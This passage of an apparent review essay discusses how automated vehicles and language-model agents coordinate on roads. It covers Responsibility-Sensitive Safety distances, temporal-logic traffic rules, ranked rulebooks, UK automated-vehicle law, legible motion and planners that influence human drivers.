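But when the copies played against themselves, versions without advantage awareness scored worse. Two identical agents that both try to be predictable and complementary still need a way to decide which one should go, like the two drivers at the narrowing. A test against recordings can't reveal this need, because the recorded player's moves are already fixed.

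Other models may depend on different parts of a prompt. In *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026) had language models control two merging cars, neither of which had right of way. They paused the simulation while each model answered. OpenAI's o3 never collided but left gaps of 9.3 metres, compared with 3.9 for people. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the human gap but collided in 25% of runs, compared with 3% for people.

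The researchers then removed parts of the prompt. When they removed the instruction to choose between going and yielding before planning a speed, o3 behaved more like people, but Gemini's collision rate rose to 38%. When they removed the instruction to act like a human, Gemini's rate fell to 15%. Yang and colleagues tested their principles separately only on DeepSeek, so a designer using another model would have to repeat that test.

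### Could imitation have found the same thing?

Yang and colleagues argue that an agent can't recover the logic of human coordination by imitating trajectories. They trained four small networks on human decisions: one on all encounters, one on those without collisions, one on the top two groups, and one on only the best group. In 1,000 simulated games per pairing, none matched the copy with the principles, and the network trained on only the best group did worst.

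A simpler explanation for that last result is that an agent that has seen only smooth encounters has never seen how people recover from a bad start. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* describes a cloned driving policy that ran into a slowing car because its training data contained too few of the moments before a stop. The selected examples lacked that information, but a larger and more varied set might contain it.

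The imitators may also have had less to learn from. They trained on the human decision at each sampled moment, whereas a language model made four decisions in each two-second window. If all four went into training, the copies of the model had about four times as many examples, including situations that the model's earlier choices led to. DAgger helps an imitator in the same way.

A stronger test would combine human data with practice, as Cornelisse and colleagues did with as little as 30 minutes of human driving. The Tsinghua games total about six hours. Four small clones have failed so far, but better imitation might still succeed.

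The study's own reinforcement-learning test comes closer. Two agents started as clones of the human players, then practised against a pool of fixed opponents. One earned reward only from the game, and its estimated collision probability settled at about 0.15. The other also earned reward for low entropy, complementary angles and the combined welfare of both players, and its estimated collision probability settled at about 0.05. This second agent had the highest combined score of all the agents in the tournament.

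But the second agent's reward also doubled the weight on collision risk, and the published formula has no separate term for advantage awareness, so the comparison doesn't isolate the three principles. Each agent trained for 256,000 steps, compared with 20 billion in Cornelisse and colleagues' work. In a doctoral thesis at Leeds, Wang (2026) trained simulated pedestrians and vehicles together under human-like limits on perception and movement. They learned to yield and to adjust their speed smoothly, and their behaviour closely matched recorded traffic. Such limits may therefore produce some of the behaviour that Yang and colleagues attribute to stated norms.

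### A local convention or general conditions?

Yang and colleagues call their principles social norms, but the principles are closer to a description of how a convention works. A social norm in Bicchieri's sense requires normative expectations, which the experiment didn't measure.

The principles of predictability and complementary behaviour are compatible with different conventions. Where the road narrows, an agent could satisfy both whether the local rule favours the nearer car or the farther one.

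Advantage awareness does choose between solutions, so a local convention enters here. Judging who is better placed is also more complicated than the prompt suggests, since it treats both higher speed and a shorter distance as advantages. In the human merging data that Mohammad and colleagues used, drivers with a larger projected lead at the merge point were more likely to go first, but for the same lead, the faster driver was less likely to go first.

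The principle that the car gets priority because it has less to lose is even more specific to the game. An agent that became more assertive at the Munich zebra crossing because it was the car would break both the law and local practice. A designer could keep the other two principles at that crossing but would have to reverse this one.

A priority rule can also make an agent confident in a wrong prediction. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving space-sharing conflicts in road user interactions through uncertainty reduction*, simulated two drivers at an intersection who form beliefs about each other's next moves. Priority rules and explicit signals made the drivers less uncertain and more likely to get through the intersection. When one driver broke the rule or sent a misleading signal, the other driver's reliance on that rule or signal could cause a collision. Low entropy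 in an agent's predictions is therefore a good sign only if the predictions are right, so an agent should keep checking whether the other driver is actually slowing.

Stating a rule is most useful when somebody already knows it. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed language models in simulated communities with arbitrary hidden rules, such as which door to leave by or how to queue. A red cross appeared on anyone who broke the rule. GPT-5.6 Sol finished its task without a violation in 44.0% of test episodes when it had to infer the rule, and in 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule. Claude Opus 5 did best among the models that had to infer the rule, at 55.3%.

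The models learned mostly from their own violations, less from other people's, and hardly at all from watching others comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol kept a false belief through 173 moves by others that contradicted it, until it received a penalty itself. On a road, where most of the evidence is other people complying, such a model would do better if someone first extracted the local rule from recordings and stated it.

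## Writing conventions as formal rules, and where this fails

Yang and colleagues stated their three principles in ordinary language and had a language model interpret them at each moment. A formal specification needs no such interpretation, because it states a rule precisely enough for a machine to check whether behaviour satisfies it. Engineers can then prove properties of the rule before any car uses it, and investigators can check a recording against it after a crash. Engineers have formally specified safe driving distances, written traffic law in logic, and ranked driving rules that may conflict.

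### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A car hemmed in on a motorway can't stop its neighbours from steering into it, so no design can rule out every accident. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye set a weaker aim. A car should never cause an accident, and it should make up for reasonable mistakes by others. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people. It formalises five common-sense rules:

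- Don't hit another car from behind.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something that others give you.
- Take care where you can't see.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

The first rule requires a safe following distance. Suppose the car ahead, travelling at speed w, suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at a rate B. It stops after w²/(2B). The car behind is travelling at speed v and takes a response time ρ to react. In the worst case it is still accelerating during that time, at a rate a, so it covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, and needs at most (v + aρ)²/(2b) to stop. The safe distance is what the car behind needs minus what the car ahead needs:

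d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B).

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Take two cars at 15 m/s (54 km/h), a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², a gentlest braking of 4 m/s² for the car behind and a hardest braking of 8 m/s² for the car ahead. The distance is

7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.06 ≈ 25.7 metres,

or 1.7 seconds of driving. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

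| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7 m |
| Car behind brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 15.0 m |
| Car behind brakes at 8 m/s² | 9.7 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 38.1 m |
| Car ahead could stop instantly | 39.8 m |
| Both cars at 5 m/s | 5.7 m |

Sixteen of the 25.7 metres come from assuming that the car behind may brake only half as hard as the car ahead.

When the distance falls below d, the car behind must brake at b or more after its response time, and keep braking until the distance is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always does this never hits the car ahead, assuming the car ahead doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. They extend the argument to sideways movement and to roads that cross, and show that if all road users followed the rules, none would collide.

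A merging car needs a safe distance both ahead and behind. If it is 4.5 metres long and the same parameters apply to the driver behind, it needs an opening of about 56 metres. In a lane where all cars kept exactly 25.7 metres apart, no such opening would exist until somebody made room. People merge into much smaller spaces, and in the merging data that Mohammad and colleagues used, drivers left gaps of 3.9 metres. With the parameters above, RSS allows a gap that small only when both cars are travelling at less than about 3.6 m/s, or 13 km/h.

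Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated this problem. They reject as over-cautious any rule that lets a car change lanes only if nobody else has to slow down. RSS lets a merging car make others brake, provided they can do so in time. Whether the car can merge in dense traffic then depends on the parameters, which they want regulators to set.

At the narrowing, where neither driver has priority, RSS treats the situation as safe while both cars can still stop before the gap, and requires both to brake if they lose that margin. This prevents a crash but leads to the "both yield" outcome, and the drivers still need a convention to settle who goes first.

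Later work has made the mathematics more rigorous but hasn't settled the parameter values. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that the rule for following another vehicle prevents collisions, and produced Python code to which the proof still applies. In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on the assumptions that safety models of this kind make about other road users, but the standard doesn't set values for those assumptions.

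### Traffic law in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about what is true at different times. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues used it to express the rules of German motorways in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020). They collected the rules from the German traffic code, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and lawyers' advice. They then restated each rule precisely in ordinary language so that lawyers could check it. Finally, they defined the terms each rule needed and combined them into a formula.

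Their rule on following distance has this form:

G(L ∧ F ∧ ¬O[0, t](C ∧ P¬C) ⇒ D).

L means that the two cars are in the same lane, F that the other car is in front, C that it is cutting in, and D that the automated car keeps a safe distance. G means "at every moment", O[0, t] means "at some moment in the last t seconds", and P means "at the previous moment". The part after ¬O is true if a cut-in has just begun. In words, the automated car must always keep a safe distance from a car ahead in its lane, unless that car began cutting in within the last t seconds. The exception gives the automated car time to restore the distance after the other car has shortened it.

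Other rules in the set forbid braking hard without a reason, driving slowly enough to impede traffic, and moving into the right-hand lane when a car is about to join from a slip road. The last rule states a road courtesy in a form that a program can check. Maierhofer and colleagues tested the formulas on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles.

When rules are written in formal logic, two investigators who use the same recording and the same definitions must agree on whether a car broke a rule. But it may still have been impossible for the car to obey every rule at once.

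*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2022), by the same research group, extends the method to junctions with lights, with signs and with neither. According to the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), some temporal logics can also measure how far a car satisfies or breaks a rule, which helps a planner choose between imperfect options. Much recent work focuses on the laborious task of turning legal text into formulas. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) translates traffic rules into the logic programming language Prolog, and *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives requirements for specific driving scenarios from laws and regulations.

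All this work starts from written legal sources. No written rule sets who goes first at the Braunschweig narrowing, so a designer would have to base the formula on field observations, and it would be only as reliable as those observations. For example, the order of arrival predicts who goes first there too weakly to serve as a rule that a car must always follow.

### Ranked rulebooks

Rules can conflict. If a car's only safe path crosses a solid line, for example, the car has to break one of them. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method used for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, so that a car that has to exceed it does so as briefly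 as possible.

A rulebook then ranks the rules. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranked rule less. If a car must either hit an obstacle or cross a double line, and the rule against collisions ranks higher, the car crosses the line.

The ranking need not be complete. In Censi and colleagues' example of passing an obstacle, "don't get blocked" ranks above both "stay in your lane" and "keep your distance from the obstacle", but the last two are not ranked against each other. The rulebook then rules out stopping behind the obstacle but allows the car either to squeeze past within its lane or to swing wide. A city authority could add the missing priority. Censi and colleagues prove that adding priorities never reverses a preference already in the rulebook, so a national rulebook can serve as the base for local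 ones.

A planner that is guaranteed to follow its rulebook can still behave badly if the rules are ranked badly. In one experiment by Censi and colleagues, a car travelling at 9.5 m/s detected two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, too close to avoid both. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and crashed at a lower speed. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above those that others had caused, it stayed in its lane and crashed at a higher speed into the vehicle coming the wrong way. The planner followed its rulebook correctly both times. Censi and colleagues conclude that the public, not engineers, should settle priorities that concern safety and liability.

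*An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) describes rulebooks as a response to the difficulty of fully obeying formal rules in an open environment, but notes that designers must still document the hierarchy explicitly in advance. Researchers have since combined ranking with the other approaches. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) combines ranking with a temporal logic that can measure violations, and cites earlier work that expressed RSS in the same logic. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) applies partly ranked rules to several agents planning at once, which is closer to the problem at the narrowing.

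### Words without fixed boundaries

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general terms have an "open texture". A rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers a car, but its wording doesn't settle whether it covers a toy car or roller skates. Lawmakers can't settle all such cases in advance because they can't foresee every combination of facts.

Driving rules are full of vague terms. German motorway drivers may pass a queue on the right only at a "slightly higher speed", which a program can't check until somebody chooses a number. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) points out that replacing "driver" with "autonomous system" in the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to road rules, would leave the text just as imprecise. In RSS, the vagueness of "reasonable care" moves into the parameters. The mathematics doesn't show whether it is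 reasonable to assume braking of 8 m/s² rather than 6. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly notes that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

But legislators often draw a sharp line through a vague area, as with speed limits, and drivers cope. Maierhofer and colleagues add that traffic law is imprecise partly because courts have to judge cases with little evidence. An automated vehicle records its surroundings, so a precise rule is practical for it even though it wasn't for human drivers.

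This answers Hart's argument as far as checking the car goes. A regulator can choose 8 m/s² and every car can comply. But choosing a number doesn't make it match what other drivers consider reasonable, and they will go on judging the car by their own vaguer standard. If it refuses a gap that any local driver would take, they will think it too cautious even if it met the specification.

### Conditions that nobody states

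Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a different problem, which affects even precise rules. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he imagines a pupil who has learned to add 2 repeatedly. After 1000 the pupil writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and insists that this is continuing in the same way. The teacher can explain the rule again, but the pupil could interpret the explanation differently too. People agree on how to follow a rule because they share a practice, and adding more rules cannot produce that agreement.

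The sociologist Harold Garfinkel asked students to write down an everyday conversation and, beside it, what the speakers had understood each other to mean. Whenever he asked them to make the explanation more complete, there was more left to explain, and they eventually gave up. In *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967) he argued that every agreement carries an unspoken "et cetera" clause, covering conditions that people recognise when they meet them but couldn't have listed beforehand.

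The designers of RSS repeatedly recognised that a rule gave the wrong answer before they had a better one. They began with the rule that a driver who hits another car from behind is responsible, but then thought of a car that stops on a hill and rolls backwards into the car behind, and of one that reverses fast into a parking space. For traffic lights, they considered blaming whoever has the red light, until they imagined a car stuck in the junction after its light had changed.

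A computer, unlike Wittgenstein's pupil, has no choice about how to continue. Its program determines what it does in every situation, so it doesn't need a further rule for interpreting the first. Wittgenstein's argument therefore doesn't show that machines can't follow formal rules. But it does mean that a proof about the code can't establish that people would say the machine is following the same rule. Establishing that requires testing the machine in situations its designers didn't think of and having people who know the practice judge what it does.

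### Exceptions that depend on context

Some exceptions are easy to foresee. A driver may have to pass a red light because a police officer is waving traffic through, or leave a lane because of debris. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) splits each rule into a premise about the situation and a conclusion about what the car must do, and writes such exceptions into the premise.

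The lists grow quickly because exceptions have their own exceptions. An officer's signal to go overrides a red light, but not if a child has just run into the road. Context can also change what a movement means, as when a police car weaves across a motorway to hold back the traffic behind it. Drivers could not work out from a list of permitted manoeuvres that they should slow down and stay behind the car.

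Ranking the rules makes much of the conflict between them manageable, since a rule against hitting people automatically overrides every rule below it. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in use and estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs, any of which might conflict. They would sort the rules into about a dozen groups, so that the main task is to rank the groups.

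In a strict ranking, the smallest violation of a higher rule outweighs the largest violation of a lower one. If staying in lane ranks above keeping clear of obstacles, a self-driving car will pass a parked van with centimetres to spare rather than put a wheel over the line. Most drivers would weigh the two rules according to how narrow the gap was and how empty the other lane was. A rulebook can imitate this by giving the two rules equal rank and adding their weighted scores. But someone has to choose the weights, and those that suit a quiet street may not suit a busy one.

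### Expectations that change once the rule is known

Even an accurate description of a convention could stop being true once machines follow it. Where a road narrows, the risk of a crash keeps both drivers cautious. If everybody knows that automated cars always brake for an oncoming driver who doesn't give way, that driver no longer risks a crash and does best to go every time. Human drivers might still let the nearer car go first among themselves, but the convention would no longer hold when one of the cars was automated.

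People respond to following distances in the same way. A car that keeps 25.7 metres at 15 m/s leaves plenty of room for another driver to cut in. Each time that happens, the car has to drop back by a car's length plus a new safe distance, which delays it by about two seconds. On an open road, ten cut-ins would therefore delay the passenger by only about 20 seconds. Giving way like this does more harm at a busy merge or among a crowd of pedestrians, where the car may not get through at all.

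Writing a rule down can also create the expectations that a convention needs. People drive on the same side of the road partly because the same law applies to everybody, and everybody knows that it does. A published rule that automated cars yield, where a road narrows, to whoever is nearer to the narrow stretch could work in the same way. But Fung's account of priority from the right in Belgium showed that a written rule isn't enough by itself; drivers also have to see others follow it.

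A designer can limit the problem by using formal rules only to exclude dangerous actions. A learned policy then chooses among the remaining actions and adapts as local practice changes. Censi and colleagues propose something like this when they suggest learning how much clearance drivers leave around obstacles. They argue that if safety rules rank above the learned clearance, the car can adapt to the local driving culture without compromising safety, even if somebody tampers with the data.

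This is the most convincing defence of formal rules, although it depends on what the top rules cover. A car that learned from drivers who pass cyclists at half a metre could frighten cyclists without breaking a rule against collisions. The top rules also favour some conventions over others. With the parameters of the worked example, they would forbid the gaps people accept when they merge, regardless of what the policy had learned about local practice. A designer should therefore test the top rules against recordings of ordinary encounters and examine those where the rules would have stopped a competent driver.

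### How British law handles the gap

In 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart, which advise on law reform, asked the public how automated vehicles should treat rules that people sometimes bend. They asked whether a vehicle might mount the pavement to avoid a collision, to let an emergency vehicle pass or to keep traffic moving. The Highway Code forbids driving on the pavement except to reach property lawfully or in an emergency, but doesn't list what counts as an emergency. The Commissions also asked whether a vehicle might ever edge through a crowd of pedestrians, putting anyone who refused to move at some risk of injury.

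A human driver decides on the spot whether to edge forward among pedestrians, and a court may judge the decision later. A manufacturer has to decide in advance for every vehicle it sells. If its cars never edge forward, pedestrians can hold them up indefinitely, but if they do, the company has deliberately programmed a risk to people on foot.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a vehicle to be able to travel autonomously "safely and legally", and tells the government to write safety principles aimed at making such vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, the same phrase is already the legal benchmark for human driving. Parliament thus kept a broad standard instead of listing permitted exceptions, and left officials to apply it.

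The government published a draft of the principles in June 2026, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 September, according to the law firm CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Under the draft, self-driving vehicles should

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code;
2. keep control of the vehicle at all times;
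3. predict, detect and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to road and weather conditions;
5. behave predictably and signal their intentions clearly;
6. improve road safety for everybody;
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk;
8. interact safely with the emergency services;
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design;
10. take account of the particular territory where they operate.

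The draft doesn't rank these principles, so designers can't tell from it what to do when following the Highway Code would make a car less predictable or less safe. It also sets no numerical target. The Department for Transport argues that early fleets will be too small to show statistically whether they meet one, and proposes to judge vehicles by behaviour that examiners can observe.

In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the "careful and competent" standard and 39% opposed it, and many wanted a clearer definition. The 2025 call for evidence didn't produce one. For automated lane-keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the national programme for training driving examiners. This would replace a definition in words with people whose judgement others already trust, in line with Wittgenstein's argument.

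The tenth principle, which matters most for unwritten conventions, is that data from human drivers should represent comparable places and British drivers who are sober, attentive and follow traffic rules. Data from comparable places helps a car learn local practice, but selecting drivers who follow the rules could remove some of that practice, because few drivers would qualify at a junction where everybody bends a rule. A car trained on the remaining drivers might then mispredict what everybody else will do, so a designer should keep the excluded recordings for prediction, even if the car must not copy the driving in them.

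### When experts would let a vehicle depart from a rule

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) put a case of this kind to 18 specialists in automated driving, twelve from universities and six from industry. A video showed an automated car behind a cyclist travelling at half the car's speed. Double yellow lines meant the car was not allowed to cross into the opposite lane, which was empty, and the passenger was on the way to an important meeting.

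The researchers asked what would happen next and why. Several experts expected the car to stay behind the cyclist because its programming would make it obey the law. Others thought the human driver would take control and overtake. Some also volunteered what the car *should* do. Only one of these, the sole participant with a background in automated vehicle law, said it should stay behind. Several said it should overtake, since following would frustrate people in the car and behind it, and might make the cyclist nervous. The interviewers didn't ask directly what the car should do, so the answers don't show what all 18 experts thought about that.

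One expert said that British law already makes an exception that lets drivers overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph. Lawmakers turned a common judgement into a number, so a driver who made the same judgement about a cyclist at 12 mph would break the law.

Nearly all the experts put safety first, but they disagreed about which action was safer. Some favored staying behind, and others favored overtaking to keep traffic flowing. One participant thought a car should match the speed of surrounding traffic, even above the limit, if that was safer, but should obey the law at roundabouts where local drivers ignore it. Suryana and colleagues conclude that a fixed hierarchy of reasons would be hard to build into a car.

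They propose three guidelines. The car must always put safety first. It should obey the law by default, but may depart from it within careful limits when obeying it would defeat a more important value. When strict compliance interferes with legitimate aims such as comfort or efficiency, the car should take the practical course, as long as safety is fully maintained. The experts came mainly from the Netherlands, the United States and Britain, and the study didn't include regulators or cyclists as groups, who might give less weight to a passenger's meeting.

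A designer who tried to write the guidelines as a rulebook would need to add a threshold for how much delay justifies crossing the double line. Ranking the line against delay would not produce the behaviour the experts suggested. If the line ranks higher, the car will follow the cyclist for as long as the line continues, and if delay ranks higher, the car will cross at once to save a second. On a road where the car would otherwise travel at 50 km/h, every kilometre behind the cyclist adds 72 seconds. A regulator could set the threshold, or a designer could estimate it from how long careful drivers wait before they pull out.

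## Showing intention through movement

Under the British draft principles, a self-driving vehicle should behave predictably and signal its intentions clearly. Roboticists treat these as two separate properties, and improving one can make the other worse. The conflict arises with implicit cues, because the same movement has to take the vehicle where it is going and show other people what it will do next.

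*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes legibility from predictability. Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer can infer a robot's goal from its movement so far. Predictability is how well the movement matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) illustrates the difference with handwriting. People try to write legibly for others, but in a diary they use their usual scrawl, which is what a friend who opened it would expect to find.

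### From partial movement to a goal

Imagine a robot hand reaching for one of two bottles that stand close together. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that the observer expects the hand to move efficiently, so that a path becomes exponentially less probable as its cost rises. The cost might simply be the length of the path. When the hand has moved from its start S to a point Q, the probability that it is heading for goal G is

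P(G | S→Q) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(S→Q) − V(Q, G)) / exp(−V(S, G)).

P(G) is the probability the observer gave goal G beforehand, C(S→Q) is the cost of the movement so far, and V is the lowest possible cost of getting from a point to the goal. A goal is therefore probable if the movement so far has taken little or no detour on the way to it.

Suppose the bottles are a metre ahead and 20 cm apart, the hand starts midway between them, and every 10 cm of travel adds a penalty of 1. If the hand goes straight for the right-hand bottle, it is only 5 cm right of centre at the halfway point, and an observer who started at 50% is 55% sure of the goal. If the hand swings out to 20 cm right of centre by halfway instead, the observer is 68% sure, and the whole path is only 4% longer. The direct path is hard to read because its first half is almost as good a start toward the other bottle.

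The legibility score of a whole path is the average probability of the true goal G\*, with more weight on early moments:

legibility = ∫ P(G\* | movement up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

A simple choice for the weight f(t) is the time remaining. Dragan and Srinivasa's program starts from the most efficient path and changes it step by step to raise the score. The program had no explicit instruction to exaggerate, but its paths bulged away from the other object, much as an animator might have drawn them.

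Predictability and legibility don't always conflict. In a corridor, a robot that takes the most efficient path to one end can't appear to be heading for the other, so its most predictable movement is also its most legible.

### A car that is going to yield

On the road, an observer usually wants to know whether a car will yield rather than where it is going. Suppose a pedestrian at first thinks an approaching car is equally likely to yield or keep going. When the car is 40 metres away, 60% of drivers who are going to yield have clearly begun to brake. So have 15% of those who aren't going to yield, because they are slowing for something else. Clear braking is therefore four times as likely from a yielding car, and seeing it raises the pedestrian's belief that the car will yield from 50% to 80%.

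Another driver also means to stop but brakes late, and at 40 metres has lost only a little speed. If 30% of yielding drivers and 25% of the others have slowed only this much by then, the ratio is 1.2, and the pedestrian's belief that the car will stop rises only to about 55%, even though this car will stop just as surely as the first. A driver who wants to lose as little time as possible has a reason to brake late, but this makes the car look as if it isn't going to stop.

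The legibility score captures the difference. In this invented example, the encounter lasts four seconds and the weight is the number of seconds remaining.

| Time | Weight | Belief if the car brakes early | Belief if the car brakes late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 s | 3 | 80% | 50% |
| 2 s | 2 | 90% | 55% |
| 3 s | 1 | 95% | 80% |
| **Score** | | **0.72** | **0.54** |

Before going, a driver at the narrowing needs to be about 85% sure that the other driver will yield, so 80% isn't enough. A second cue can make up the difference. If yielding drivers pull over slightly 1.5 times as often as others, seeing the other car do so raises the odds from 4:1 to 6:1, or 86%. Multiplying the ratios like this assumes that the cues are independent. If the drivers who brake early are mostly the same ones who pull over, the second cue adds less.

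The observer also has to be paying attention for the movement to signal intention. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) represents inattention by a number λ that divides all the costs in the observer's inference. With λ at 1, early braking raises the pedestrian's belief to the 80% above. With λ at 2, the ratio of 4 shrinks to its square root, 2, and the belief reaches only 67%. As λ grows without limit, the belief approaches 50% whatever the car does.

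### Tests with human observers

Dragan and Srinivasa tested their model on 432 people recruited online. The participants watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human arm reaching for one of two targets. Some stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the target, and scored more for an early correct answer. They averaged 6.75 with the legible movement and 5.73 with the predictable one. Random guessing would have averaged about 2.5. The type of movement explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

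Other participants rated how well each movement matched their expectations. They found the direct path more predictable for the dot and the human arm, but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach, each gave a different answer. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. So a designer who computes legible movement from a cost function is also guessing what people think the robot can do.

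In the model, more exaggeration can keep raising the score even as the path becomes absurd. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited how inefficient the path could be and tested seven limits on 297 people. Legibility improved up to a limit of 40 and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people watched only the first half of a movement. Those who saw the path with a limit of 320 were less confident about the target than those who saw the one with a limit of 40, and more inclined to think the robot was going for neither object.

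Later researchers have relied less on hand-written cost functions. According to *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), some methods use inverse reinforcement learning or reinforcement learning to learn what makes movement legible. Others use diffusion models, the kind of network used in many image generators, to produce movements that range from ambiguous to distinct.

Researchers have also moved from showing people videos to having them share a space with the robot. Goyal and colleagues had 45 people walk back and forth along a hallway, putting stickers on a pad at each end, while a wheeled robot came the other way. The robot's movement showed its destination in some conditions and the side on which it meant to pass in others. People walked more smoothly when it showed the side rather than the destination, particularly if it updated its choice as they moved. They also rated that robot as more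 competent and less demanding to deal with.

In a second study, with 45 participants, legible movement still helped people walk smoothly when they were distracted, although their ratings didn't consistently reflect this. An evaluation based only on questionnaires might have missed the benefit.

A legged robot can also show its intention through posture. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, showed 210 people videos of a four-legged robot and asked what it would do next. With no signal, about 14% of answers were right, about what random guessing among the six options would give. When the robot leaned in the direction it was about to turn, or crouched or bowed to let someone pass, about 44% were right, but average confidence fell from 4.7 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale. A pedestrian might therefore still hesitate in front of a robot even after guessing its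 intention correctly.

### Planning on how people will react

A legible car changes what other people believe, but a planner can also choose the car's movements to influence what people do. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, pointed out that autonomous cars traditionally predicted where other drivers would go and then planned to stay out of their way. This made the cars defensive and hard to read, because a car that treats others' movements as fixed has no reason to try to change them.

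Their planner uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate what the human driver wants, and assumes that the driver will respond to the car's movement in the best way for themselves. If u is the car's plan and h(u) is the driver's best response, the car chooses the u that maximises

R(u, h(u)),

where R is the car's own reward. Game theorists call this a leader–follower game, because one party moves and the other adapts.

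The planner produced several manoeuvres that nobody had programmed. The car merged in front of a driver to make them slow down, blocked two lanes so that a driver would switch to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that the other driver would go first. In a test with human drivers, the car changed their behaviour as planned.

In the later paper *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), the car also edged forward at an intersection to see whether it could go through. Edging can give the car information that waiting would not. Suppose the car estimates a 50% chance that the other driver is paying attention, and that 80% of attentive drivers slow down when it edges forward, while 10% of inattentive ones slow for some other reason. If the other driver slows, the car's estimate rises to 89%. If not, it falls to 18% and the car should stay where it is. In the researchers'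 tests, a car that probed drivers this way learned about them much better than one that only watched.

A planner of this kind is biased toward going first at the narrowing. If it assumes that the other driver will see its move and respond sensibly, it will always go, whatever the local convention, because it gains more by going first than by yielding. But if one driver in five fails to notice or refuses to give way, the car should yield, because it needs to be about 85% sure that the other driver will let it through. A planner should therefore allow for drivers who don't give way.

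### When influence becomes pushing or misleading

Influence can serve different people's interests. In *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, a 2018 study, autonomous cars guide human drivers into an arrangement of lanes that lets more traffic through. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, define influence as robot behaviour that changes a person's behaviour and raises the robot's reward. Backing up to let someone go and cutting in front of them can both meet this definition, since it doesn't depend on whether the other person gains or loses.

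Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, observed that as engineers get better at optimising a car's behaviour, the car goes from too cautious to too aggressive. They proposed a courtesy term, which penalises the car for any extra inconvenience it causes another driver. A model with this term also matched human driving in highway recordings more closely than a purely selfish one.

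A convention can provide the baseline for measuring how much a car's action harms another driver. If drivers at the narrowing expect the other car to go first, going ahead of it reduces that driver's payoff from 2 to 1 and raises the car's own payoff by the same amount. A car that gives the other driver's loss more weight than its own gain will therefore yield. If the convention gives the car priority, the other driver loses nothing they had reason to expect when the car goes first.

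Courtesy doesn't cover everything that can be wrong with influencing people. A merging car can push another driver by leaving them no choice but to brake or crash, even if they understand what it is doing. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety limits pushing by requiring that the other driver have enough time to brake, but a car could stay within that limit and still force its way into every queue.

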